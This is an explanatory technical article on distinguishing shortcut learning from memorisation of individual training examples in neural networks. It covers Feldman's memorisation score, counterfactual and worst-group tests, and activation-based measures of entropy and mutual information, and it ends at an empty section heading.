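# Telling shortcut learning from memorised training examples by a neural network's activation statistics

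## Two ways a network can memorise

A neural network can fit its training data almost perfectly and still fail on new data. One cause is *heuristic memorisation*, or shortcut learning, in which the network relies on a surface cue that goes with the right answer in its training data but not in general. Another is *example-level memorisation*, in which the network fits individual training examples without learning any rule that carries over to new inputs. The two faults call for different remedies, but ordinary accuracy figures often don't show which one a network has. One way to look for the difference is to measure how much the responses of the network's neurons vary.

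### Classifiers, neurons and test sets

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into "cow" and "horse" or film reviews into "positive" and "negative". The correct class of an input is its label. A neural network sorts inputs using layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. A layer of 512 neurons turns each photograph into 512 activations, and the last layer converts the numbers it receives into a score for each class.

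Training adjusts a network's weights until its answers match the labels of the examples in the training set. To test whether the network has learned anything that applies beyond those examples, developers normally set aside a random part of their data before training. This held-out set contains new examples of the same kind, so a cue that accompanies the label in the training set also accompanies it there. In a shifted test set, the cue no longer accompanies the label. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, most cows in the held-out set will too, while a shifted test set might show cows on beaches.

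### One rule or many associations

The cow on grass is a real case of heuristic memorisation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that recognise cows in ordinary pictures but fail when the cows appear away from grassland. It also describes a text case, in which the language model BERT could beat chance at finding the correct line of argument in a dataset of natural-language arguments just by detecting the word "not".

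In both cases the network has stored a single rule that covers many training examples. The cue the rule depends on, the grass or the word "not", is the spurious feature. The rule also applies to new inputs, and its answers are mostly right as long as the cue still correlates with the label.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated example-level memorisation of images in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced all the training labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones, so no rule could predict the labels from the images. A network with about 1.6 million adjustable parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but it scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would give. The images randomly labelled "truck" had nothing relevant in common, so the network had to fit them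 piecemeal. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted more than 95% of about a million random labels spread over 1,000 classes.

Ordinary text contains milder cases. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, scored sentences from film reviews by how much a model's confidence in each sentence's label depended on having that sentence in the training set. "This is a monumental achievement in practically every facet of inept filmmaking" had one of the highest scores among negative sentences, while "A mess" scored zero. A model can learn from many other reviews that "mess" is negative, but from those reviews it would also learn to treat "monumental achievement" as positive, so it can only label the first sentence correctly by storing something particular to it.

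A network with this fault holds many separate associations, although they can make one another easier to learn. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different random starting points on the same randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but their predictions on unseen images became confident and conflicted with one another, so they had not converged on a common rule. However, networks trained on more images needed to see each one fewer times. The curve that Attri and Guth fitted gives just under 60 times with 3,125 images and about 36 times with all 50,000. The effect persisted when they replaced the photographs with random pixels, and they have not yet explained it.

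### How the distinction arose

The random-label experiment, which Zhang and colleagues presented at a conference in 2017, mattered because the same network design also fits the true labels perfectly and then classifies about 86% of the test images correctly. A network that could effectively learn only fairly simple rules would have failed to fit random labels, so the experiment undercut theorists' hope of explaining the network's success on test images by such a limit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still counts the result as strong evidence against that explanation. For diagnosis, the result means that perfect training accuracy can't show whether a network has learned the task or nothing general.

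In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested whether networks learn real data the way they learn noise. They trained a network for a single pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points. With real images, the network classified many examples correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time, which makes sense if some images fit a shared pattern better than others. With random data, the examples differed much less. When they randomised only part of the labels, the network learned simple patterns first. Its accuracy on validation images, which it does not train on, peaked before it had fitted the training set, and declined as it went on to fit the noise.

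The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) reports that later work supports this and explains why. Early in training, the weight updates from wrongly labelled examples conflict and largely cancel, while those from examples that share a pattern reinforce each other. A widespread shortcut is also a shared pattern, so a network will probably learn it early.

Geirhos and colleagues established shortcut learning as a named problem in 2020. Researchers had known it by other names, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language). Their paper sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. A rule that works on the training set but fails on held-out data uses what they call overfitting features. A shortcut works on both but fails on a shifted test set. The intended rule works on all three datasets. In their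 toy example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the image, which could not be detected from its held-out results.

The terms "heuristic memorisation" and "example-level memorisation" come from *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* by Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022), who induced both in controlled amounts. To induce heuristic memorisation, they coloured handwritten digits so that the colour matched the label in a chosen fraction of the training images, called the shortcut strength, α. In film reviews, adjectives such as "good" and "awful" served as the shortcut. To induce example-level memorisation, they shuffled a fraction of the labels, called the label noise, β, on ordinary digits and reviews.

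### Is a shortcut memorised?

Many researchers would not call shortcut learning memorisation. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in the published version of the 2024 survey, find no widely adopted definition of memorisation. They use the word only for learning details of particular examples and call the rest "pattern learning". *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) makes the same distinction.

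The best argument for the narrow usage is that it comes with a test. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines how far a training procedure memorises the label y of an example x as a difference between two probabilities:

mem = Pr[the network predicts y for x, after training with the example] − Pr[the network predicts y for x, after training without it]

A value near 1 means that the network gets the example right only because it trained on it. Examples that the network gets right through a common shortcut score near 0. If a training set has thousands of pictures of cows on grass, a network trained without one of them will still label that picture a cow. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, apply similar reasoning to models that learn from unlabelled images. One model could identify the missing foreground of a training photograph,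 a black swan, from a patch of water in the background. When the photograph was unfamiliar, the water was only enough for it to predict some sort of waterbird. Meehan and colleagues call an association correlation if models trained on similar data without the image would probably make it too, and memorisation otherwise. The association between water and waterbirds therefore counts as correlation, even though it may fail on a picture of a waterbird in a forest.

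Zheng and Jiang found that the parts of an example that a model most needs to memorise tend to be those that usually go with a different label, such as "monumental achievement" in a negative review. This suggests that networks often memorise the individual examples that their general patterns get wrong, which makes the two kinds of memorisation almost opposites.

The argument for using "memorise" in the broader sense is that both kinds of memorisation fail where the stored mapping no longer holds. Bansal and colleagues say that a network memorises the mapping from a spurious feature to a label. That mapping is true of the training data but not of the task. Geirhos and colleagues come close to the same view: in one of their illustrations of shortcut learning, a student learns a history book by rote and does well in a multiple-choice exam.

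The narrow usage is more precise, but it is not settled either. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures memorisation by how accurately a network can predict random labels attached to its training images. On CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, that measure did not correlate with scores based on Feldman's definition. In work on language models, the word often means reproducing training text word for word. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, point out that a model can do even this by rule, for instance by continuing a numbered sequence it may never have seen. Since "memorisation" alone can mean any of these things, the adjectives "heuristic" and "example-level" are needed to make the meaning clear.

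Example-level memorisation is also not always a fault. Feldman argues that when data has a long tail of rare types, such as an uncommon bird that appears once in the training set, the best policy is to fit these single examples. The learner cannot tell whether each one is an outlier or the only sample of a type that will appear again. In Feldman's numerical illustration, with 50,000 examples drawn from a long-tailed distribution, a learner that does not fit the one-off examples does about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible. Zheng and Jiang found support for this in text, where deleting the most memorised training examples lowered test accuracy more than deleting random ones.

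### Rare shortcuts

The two kinds are clearly distinct when thousands of examples share the cue, but less so when only a few do. Leino and Fredrikson (2019), in *Stolen Memories*, trained a face classifier on a set that included one photograph of Tony Blair against a distinctive pink background. The network relied on the background to recognise Blair in that photograph, but mostly on his face in other pictures. The rule "pink means Blair" has the form of a shortcut and can mislead the network on any other picture with a pink background. But the network learned it from a single example and would presumably not have learned it without that example, so it also counts as memorisation by the tests of Feldman and of Meehan and colleagues.

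Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, measured how few examples a network needs to learn such a cue. They added a fixed pattern to a few training images from one class, then checked how often adding the same pattern to test images raised the network's score for that class. When the pattern was strong random noise, altering one to three images in a training set of 50,000 or 60,000 had a marked effect. Accuracy on unaltered test images barely changed. It also became easier for an outsider to identify the altered images as members of the training set, which is a typical sign that a network has memorised individual examples.

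In the extreme case, each example has its own cue. *How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2023) studies backgrounds of pure noise that have no relation to the label. Such a spurious feature is "memorised" even in the narrow sense, because the network can link a background to a label only by having trained on that image. The paper measures this link by the covariance between an image's true label g and the network's output for the background alone. For two simplified models of neural networks, it shows that this covariance is at most about γ√R·√Var(g), where R is the model's error on new data and γ reflects how similar the background alone looks to the full image in the model's internal features. This limit on memorising such cues is therefore lower for a model that generalises better.

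### The diagnostic question

In practice, the task is to use unlabelled inputs to determine whether a trained network has one of the two faults, both, or neither.

Accuracy on labelled data only partly distinguishes shortcut learning from memorised examples. In the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, the validation data did not share the shortcut, and validation accuracy fell both as the shortcut grew stronger and as label noise increased, so a low score alone could not identify the cause. A shifted test set aimed at one cue is more informative, but someone has to suspect the cue first, then collect and label the examples. Feldman's test requires the original training data and repeated retraining.

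Bansal and colleagues propose looking at the activations instead. In their toy example, a small network must separate points on two concentric circles. In one version of the data, they add an extra feature whose sign reveals the label. In another, they shuffle the labels, so the network has to fit the points individually. Neurons trained with the extra feature respond in a largely uniform way, while the responses of those trained on shuffled labels vary widely, both from point to point and from neuron to neuron. Entropy and mutual information measure these two kinds of variation, and they can be computed without labels, using only inputs similar to those in the training set.

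## Testing for each kind directly, and why the remedies differ

The most direct way to diagnose either fault is to change its suspected cause and see whether the network's answers change. This means altering the cue for a suspected shortcut, and retraining the network without the example for suspected memorisation.

### A constructed example

A hypothetical case shows why ordinary accuracy is not enough. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 photographs, half of cows and half of horses. In 9,500 of them the background matches the label, with cows on grass and horses on sand. In the other 500 the backgrounds are swapped. One network has learned only the background. A second, idealised network trained on the same photographs with 20% of the labels flipped at random. It ignores the background and gives every photograph the label of the most similar animal in its training set.

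| Accuracy on | Background rule | Copying the most similar animal's label |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 95% | 100% |
| Similar test data, correct labels | 95% | about 80% |
| Test data with random backgrounds | 50% | about 80% |
| Test data with contradictory backgrounds | 0% | about 80% |

The copying network gets every training photograph "right" because the most similar animal is the one in that very photograph. On a new photograph, the most similar animal has a flipped label one time in five, whatever the background. (This assumes that it is always the right species.)

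On test data similar to the training data, the two networks score 95% and 80%, but the gap depends on how many labels were wrong. With 5% of the labels flipped, both would score about 95%, and only testing with changed backgrounds would distinguish them. Training accuracy isn't a reliable guide either, since a real network could rely on the background and also memorise the 500 exceptions, and so reach 100%.

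### Testing for a shortcut

A tester who suspects a particular cue can group labelled test examples by class and cue, then compare the network's accuracy across the groups. The lowest is called the worst-group accuracy. Waterbirds, a common benchmark, combines pictures of birds with separate backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, report that an ordinarily trained network has an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds but only 62.6% on its worst group. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people are men, the figures are 94.9% and 47.7%.

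Low accuracy on one group doesn't prove that the network learned a shortcut. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) point out in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that groups in real data can differ in other ways, such as having more wrong labels. A counterfactual test is stricter. The tester changes the cue in an example without changing the correct label, then checks whether the prediction changes.

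Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated this process for text classifiers in *UNMASK*. They tested BERT and a related language model, RoBERTa, on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A larger language model, GPT-4o, proposed 625 surface patterns, each with a line of code to detect it. Ravuru and Srivastava discarded faulty and redundant patterns, checked statistically which patterns were associated with a label, and kept the ten that scored highest.

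They then screened each pattern for signs that the model relied on it. For example, negative words such as "never" in the second sentence often go with contradiction. A model that relies on them should predict contradiction too often for pairs that contain such a word but have a different correct label. They used a one-sided z-test to compare that rate with the rate for pairs without the pattern. All ten patterns passed this test on both models.

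The counterfactual test was more selective. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern but keep the correct label, and another language model checked the results. A pattern passed if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01. Nine of the ten patterns passed on BERT and six on RoBERTa. Word overlap had the largest effect. When the two sentences no longer shared more than two words, the probability of "implies" fell by 15 points.

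Screening alone would therefore probably have overstated RoBERTa's reliance on shortcuts. But a pattern that fails the counterfactual test may still be harmful. The pattern that failed on both models combined words like "always" in the first sentence with words like "never" in the second. Removing it lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points, nearly as much as removing the verified negation pattern did (7.9). However, only 27 examples were usable, and Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that size. They lean towards thinking the models don't use this pattern, but the result is better treated as inconclusive.

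Film reviews served as a control. Words like "terrible" go with a negative label there because they express the opinion that the model is supposed to detect, so they shouldn't count as shortcuts. Of the 13 such patterns with enough examples to test, none did. The method can find only cues that a line of code can detect, which excludes topic and style, and an edit may change more than the cue. A human reviewer judged that 94 of 100 accepted edits had kept the correct label.

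Comparing several networks' predictions can also give a hint of shortcut learning. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, trained groups of three networks on handwritten digits whose colour revealed the class, then tested them on uncoloured digits. When the shortcut was strong, the networks made confident but conflicting predictions on most images. With a subtler cue, a single coloured pixel in every image, their predictions eventually agreed again, so agreement doesn't rule out a shortcut. Disagreement isn't proof of one either, because the networks that Attri and Guth trained on random labels also made confident, conflicting predictions on unseen images.

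### Testing for memorised examples

Feldman's score tests directly for example-level memorisation by measuring how much training on an example changes the network's chance of predicting that example's label. In the constructed example, the background network scores 0 on every photograph, because leaving one out doesn't change its rule. When a photograph is left out, the copying network uses the label of the next most similar animal, which is correct 80% of the time, so it averages 0.2 on correctly labelled photographs and 0.8 on those with flipped labels.

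Computing the score directly requires too many training runs for most datasets. Estimating it with a standard deviation of σ takes about 1/σ² runs per example, so a σ of 0.1 would require about five million runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data and reused the same networks for every example, comparing those trained on it with those that were not. This still took 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet.

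About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more. Some were mislabelled or ambiguous, and others were just unusual. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by 2.6. A high score therefore shows that the network memorised an example, but not that removing the example would improve accuracy.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* raises the more basic objection that the score in effect measures whether the network can generalise to an example from the rest of the training set. If it can, the score will be low even if the network has also stored that example.

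### Cheaper estimates

Feldman and Zhang tried to save time by training the network once and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found 38 CIFAR-100 images with scores above 0.25, while full retraining found 18,099. Most of the memorisation had already happened in the earlier layers. Influence functions approximate the effect of removing an example without retraining, but the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that they lose accuracy in deep networks.

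More recent estimates use the loss, a number that rises as the network gives less probability to an example's label. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, simply add up each example's loss over the whole of training:

CSL(zᵢ) = Σₜ ℓ(wₜ, zᵢ)

where ℓ is the loss on example zᵢ and wₜ stands for the network's weights at step t. Examples that fit a common pattern have a low total because the network learns them early, while those that it has to memorise keep a high loss for longer. The calculation needs only one training run and costs about a ten-thousandth as much as Feldman and Zhang's method.

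Across all CIFAR-100 images, the correlation between the two scores was 0.79, but among the 5,000 most memorised images it was only 0.40. The total loss is therefore better at finding memorised examples than at ranking them. It was also very good at finding wrong labels. When Ravikumar and colleagues flipped between 1% and 10% of the labels, a randomly chosen mislabelled image had a higher total loss than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one about 98 to 99% of the time.

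The same team's later method, from Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues' *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, is about ten times faster still. It adds up how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the input. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) had used a related measure, how sharply the loss curves around an input, and *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the curvature measure to models that generate images and other data. For text classifiers, *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024) proposes pausing training once the median loss has dropped by about 95%. The network is likely to memorise texts whose labels don't yet fit its internal representations at that point.

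Loss-based scores have a weakness when the data contain a shortcut. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analyse a simplified two-class network in which the cue has strength s, the real feature has strength c, and a fraction α of the examples follow the cue. If

s(2α − 1) > c

then early in training the expected loss is below log 2, the loss of a coin-flip guess, for examples that follow the cue, and above log 2 for those that contradict it. With α at 0.95, the cue needs to be only about 11% stronger than the real feature. A perfectly clear picture of a duck on land can thus look "hard" because of its background. In Waterbirds, removing the backgrounds markedly changed the images' scores on a standard measure of difficulty. A high loss therefore can't show whether an example has the wrong label or is a minority example,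 one with the right label that contradicts the shortcut.

### What helps in each case

The usual remedies for a shortcut give minority examples more weight. One divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training set. In the constructed example, a photograph with the wrong background would count 19 times as much as one with the matching background. Another remedy, group DRO, concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss. Jo and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 90.6%.

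Upweighting can fail if the network is large enough to memorise the minority examples. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of increasing size on CelebA with reweighted groups. The smallest misclassified 25.6% of the worst group's test images. The largest fitted every training image but misclassified more than 60% of that group's test images, apparently because it used the shortcut and memorised the exceptions. Once a network fits an example, increasing that example's weight has little effect. Discarding most of the majority examples worked better, since the shortcut was then less useful for fitting the training images.

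A third option is to keep the earlier layers and retrain only the last one on balanced groups. This assumes that the earlier layers have learned the real features. Ravuru and Srivastava formed the groups from their automatically discovered patterns. On CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and non-toxic online comments, BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% earlier researchers reached with hand-labelled groups. On the sentence pairs, however, retraining BERT's last layer lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without a compensating gain in robustness.

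Developers can address example-level memorisation by changing the training examples or limiting how closely the network fits them. They can correct or remove wrong labels, using scores like total loss to find candidates. They can also delete duplicates, which make a network more likely to copy its training data. Duplicates can also distort test results. When Feldman and Zhang found a training image with a very strong influence on a test image, the two were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs.

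Regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, makes it harder for a network to fit arbitrary labels. Early stopping ends training before the network fits the examples that it can only memorise. Developers normally decide when to stop by watching accuracy on validation data, but Ravikumar and colleagues propose stopping when the overall size of the weights peaks, which requires no validation data.

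Limits on memorisation can affect small groups in opposite ways. Feldman and Zhang warn that such limits hurt under-represented groups most, because a network may have only a few examples from which to learn them. Yet Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger regularisation improved worst-group accuracy in large networks trained with reweighting. A likely explanation is that a waterbird on land shares features with thousands of waterbirds on water, so a network can learn to recognise it without memorising it, which isn't possible for a truly rare kind of image.

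### How the wrong remedy does harm

Both kinds of mistake show up in the constructed example if someone flips 10% of the labels and the network learns the background rule. The high-loss photographs are the 1,400 whose labels contradict their backgrounds: 450 genuine exceptions with correct labels and 950 ordinary photographs with wrong ones. Upweighting all 1,400 would put more than two-thirds of the extra weight on wrong labels. Deleting them would remove nine-tenths of the genuine exceptions. The other 50 exceptions have wrong labels that match their backgrounds, so the background rule would fit the remaining data perfectly.

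Jo and colleagues tested the first mistake on Waterbirds by flipping training labels at random. They compared Group DRO with three other methods. AFR gives more weight to high-loss examples and retrains the last layer. KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing each example with its neighbours. Their own method, POTER, gives more weight to training images that resemble a small reference set with correct labels and known groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

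| Labels flipped | Group DRO | AFR | KNN-RAD | POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 58.7% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 74.7% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 52.9% | 68.9% | 85.3% |

At 30% noise, Group DRO and AFR were close to guessing on the worst group, below the 62.6% that ordinary training reaches without added noise. Label cleaning can also fail. When Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the minority groups, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% with 10% of those labels flipped to 7.5% with 60% flipped. At 60%, most of a minority example's closest counterparts also had wrong labels, so comparing neighbours could reinforce the errors.

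POTER still reached 78.3% in that test. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also reports that worst-group accuracy fell only slightly with up to 40% of labels corrupted, because its method gave almost all the mislabelled minority examples a weight near zero. Both methods can therefore treat a shortcut in noisy data, but they depend on a trustworthy set of examples with group labels.

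*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) confirms that the share of minority examples rises with loss. High-loss examples are therefore useful for building a balanced set, but dangerous to delete. Early stopping is also a poor remedy for a shortcut. Fazla and Hashemi found that a network trained on Waterbirds learned to use the backgrounds well before it learned to use the birds, so stopping early would probably preserve the shortcut and cut short the learning of the real feature.

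Mulchandani and Kim (2025) show in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* that leaving out a few key training examples can remove a shortcut. These are examples that teach the network the cue, not ones that contradict it. The timing of the deletion also matters. Yang and colleagues took networks that had already learned a rare cue, deleted every example containing it, and trained the networks on the remaining data for another 70 passes, as many as in the original training. The networks relied on the cue about as much as before.

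### What the direct tests require

These tests need a suspected cue, examples labelled by group, or the means to retrain the network thousands of times, which a developer with only a finished network often lacks. Total loss avoids the retraining but requires labels and a record of the training run. Measuring activations requires none of these. Feldman and Zhang's failed attempt to save time also gives some reason to examine activations. If most memorisation happens before the last layer, it may leave traces in the activations of earlier layers.

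## Measuring the entropy and mutual information of activations

Bansal and colleagues compute the entropy of each neuron, which measures how much its activation varies across inputs, and the mutual information (MI) of each pair of neurons, which measures how much the two respond to the same things.

### Both measures on 16 inputs

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a neuron's activation. Activations are continuous, so the calculation starts by dividing the neuron's range into bins and finding the share of inputs that falls in each one. The entropy of a neuron is then

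H(A) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(1/pⱼ)

where A is the neuron's activation, pⱼ is the share of inputs whose activation falls in bin j, and the sum runs over all the bins. Empty bins add nothing. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The entropy is zero if every input falls in the same bin. It is highest, at the logarithm of the number of bins, if the inputs spread evenly over all of them.

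MI is the amount by which knowing one neuron's activation reduces the uncertainty about another's:

I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

Here A and B are the activations of the two neurons, and H(A, B) is their joint entropy. The formula is the same as for a single neuron, except that each bin is now a joint cell combining one bin of A with one bin of B. MI is zero if the two neurons are unrelated, and with binned activations it can't exceed the lower of their two entropies.

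Suppose a tester runs 16 photographs through a network, and 8 of them show grass. Two neurons only copy this cue, so both are on for those 8 photographs and off for the other 8. Two other neurons are unrelated to each other. Each spreads its activations evenly over four bins, and each of the 16 photographs falls in a different joint cell. The last column of the table shows the unrelated pair when the tester has only 8 photographs, each in a different joint cell, with two photographs in each bin of each neuron.

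| | Copying one cue, 16 inputs | Unrelated, 16 inputs | Unrelated, 8 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each neuron | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Joint cells in use | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| Joint entropy | 1 bit | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| MI | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit | 2 + 2 − 4 = 0 bits | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit |

With 16 photographs, the copying neurons have lower entropy and higher mutual information than the unrelated ones, which is the pattern that Bansal and colleagues associate with heuristic memorisation. With 8, the unrelated neurons appear to share as much information as the copying ones, but only because there are too few photographs to fill the 16 cells. Knowing the first neuron's bin therefore seems to rule out two of the second neuron's four bins, which adds one bit of mutual information.

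### The procedure

Bansal and colleagues' method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of unlabelled inputs that resembles the training data. In most of their experiments on digits and film reviews, they used between 5,000 and 10,000 inputs.
2. Choose one or more layers from the part of the network that builds an internal representation of the input, leaving out the final part that turns this representation into class scores.
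3. Run every input through the network and record the activation of each neuron in those layers.
4. Divide each neuron's range, from its lowest activation to its highest, into equal bins (usually 100) and compute its entropy.
5. Estimate the MI of every pair of neurons.
6. Compare the distributions and averages of both measures with those of another network.

Finally, Bansal and colleagues draw the entropies as box plots and fit a smooth curve to the MI values. A peak in the curve marks a level of MI that many pairs of neurons share. The curve can extend below zero, although they report no negative MI values. The distributions are usually wide because each network has many neurons and even more pairs, and they warn that a moderate difference in memorisation may be hard to see.

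Bin widths scale with each neuron's activations, so multiplying all of a neuron's activations by ten doesn't change its entropy. Entropy does depend on the number of bins, and doubling that number adds about one bit if the activations are spread smoothly. An entropy of 5 bits therefore means little on its own, and a tester should use the same number of bins for every network being compared.

The paper's equation for entropy matches the formula above, but the pseudocode in its appendix also divides the result by S, the number of inputs. The equation is correct, and the published results evidently don't include the extra division. With 10,000 inputs, it would make every entropy smaller than 0.001, while the paper's charts of average entropy have scales running from about 1.5 to 3.3. Code based on the pseudocode should leave out the division, especially if it will be used to compare measurements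 made with different numbers of inputs.

### Estimating mutual information from nearest neighbours

Binning works well enough for one neuron, since 10,000 inputs spread over 100 bins average 100 per bin. But a pair of neurons with 100 bins each has 10,000 joint cells, which average only one input each. For two unrelated neurons with evenly spread activations, the estimated MI would be about 0.8 bits when the true value is zero, for the same reason as in the 8-photograph example.

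Bansal and colleagues avoid this by using the estimator from *Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, 2004), which is based on distances between data points. They also considered newer methods that train a neural network to estimate mutual information, but these would need a separate network for every pair of neurons.

The nearest-neighbour method treats each input as a point on a plane, with the activation of neuron A on the horizontal axis and that of neuron B on the vertical axis. For each point, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest other point, where the distance between two points is the larger of their horizontal and vertical gaps. It then counts how many other points are closer than this horizontally, however far away they are vertically, and how many are closer vertically. If the neurons are unrelated, many inputs will be similar on A but not on B,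 so the counts will be large. If B copies A, the same few inputs will be close on both axes, and the counts will be small. The estimate is

I(A; B) = ψ(k) + ψ(S) − (1/S) Σᵢ [ψ(nₐ(i) + 1) + ψ(n_b(i) + 1)]

where S is the number of inputs, k is the chosen number of neighbours, and nₐ(i) and n_b(i) are the horizontal and vertical counts for input i. The symbol ψ stands for the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, so the answer is in nats.

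With 10,000 inputs and k = 3, the counts for two unrelated neurons are typically about 160, and the terms cancel, so the estimate is roughly zero. For two identical neurons, both counts are 2 and the estimate is about 8.3 nats. Most pairs fall well between these extremes. For example, two neurons whose activations follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9 have an MI of 0.83 nats.

Bansal and colleagues print the formula without the two "+1" terms. These terms are necessary if the counts leave out input i itself, as they do in the paper's pseudocode. Kraskov and colleagues have a second estimator without them, but it measures separate distances along the two axes and subtracts 1/k. The omission may come from Kraskov and colleagues' formula for more than two variables, which also lacks the "+1" and is inconsistent with their formula for two.

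With 10,000 inputs and k = 3, leaving out the terms adds about 0.01 nats for unrelated neurons but 1 nat for identical ones, so the omission would exaggerate how much information redundant neurons share. Code that counts each input as its own neighbour gives the right answer without the terms, so the published values may be unaffected.

Kraskov and colleagues recommend a k between 2 and 4 for most purposes. A smaller k makes the estimate fluctuate more from sample to sample, while a larger one increases its systematic error. Bansal and colleagues do not give the value they used.

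The estimator is useful for this task because it gave zero, to within random errors of about 0.001 or less, whenever Kraskov and colleagues tested it on independent variables, although they could not prove that this always holds. A pair of neurons has only two dimensions, and Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) note in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that nearest-neighbour methods already perform well when there are few dimensions. They also stress that no MI estimator is accurate for every kind of data.

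### From one pair to a whole layer

A layer of 768 neurons, the width of the language models that Bansal and colleagues tested, has 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 pairs of neurons. With 10,000 inputs, comparing every input with every other would take about 50 million comparisons per pair of neurons, or about 15 trillion for the layer. Kraskov and colleagues describe a faster search that sorts the activations first, which would take roughly 2 million steps per pair of neurons. If only the average mutual information matters, a random sample of these pairs should give a similar answer with much less computation.

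Bansal and colleagues' table of MI values also pairs each neuron with itself. It is safer to leave these entries out of the average because they don't measure diversity. For a neuron with continuous activations, the true value is infinite, and the estimate depends only on k and the number of inputs. At 8.3 nats each, the self-pairs would raise the average by about 0.01 nats in a layer of 768 neurons and by about 0.8 nats in a layer of ten.

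Measuring MI only between pairs can also miss redundancy in larger groups. Suppose two neurons are independent and each on half the time, and a third is on when exactly one of them is on. The MI of every pair is zero, even though any two of the neurons determine the third. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that they would ideally measure MI between sets of neurons, and use pairs as an approximation.

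### The concentric circles

In their concentric-circles example, Bansal and colleagues trained the same two-layer architecture on the original points, on points with an extra number whose sign reveals the label, and on points with shuffled labels. Only the original dataset requires the network to learn a circular boundary.

The network with the shortcut had the lowest entropies, and many of its neuron pairs had high MI. The network trained on shuffled labels had the highest entropies, and most of its pairs had low MI. The network that learned the real boundary had entropies in between, and its MI values peaked at a different level from those of the other two.

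The geometry of the task suggests why. A first-layer neuron's response usually depends on which side of a straight line a point is on and how far it is from that line. No single line separates two concentric circles, so the network has to combine lines at several angles, and its neurons will respond differently to the same point. When the input includes the extra number, one threshold on that number is enough to separate the classes, and all the neurons can use it. Shuffled labels require many more distinctions, because neighbouring points often have different labels. Bansal and colleagues similarly suggest that a network needs a more complex function to memorise individual points than to apply a shortcut.

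They hypothesised from this example that heuristic memorisation produces low entropy and high mutual information, and that example-level memorisation produces high entropy and low mutual information. The circles only illustrate these hypotheses, which they then tested with images and text.

### Outliers and silent neurons

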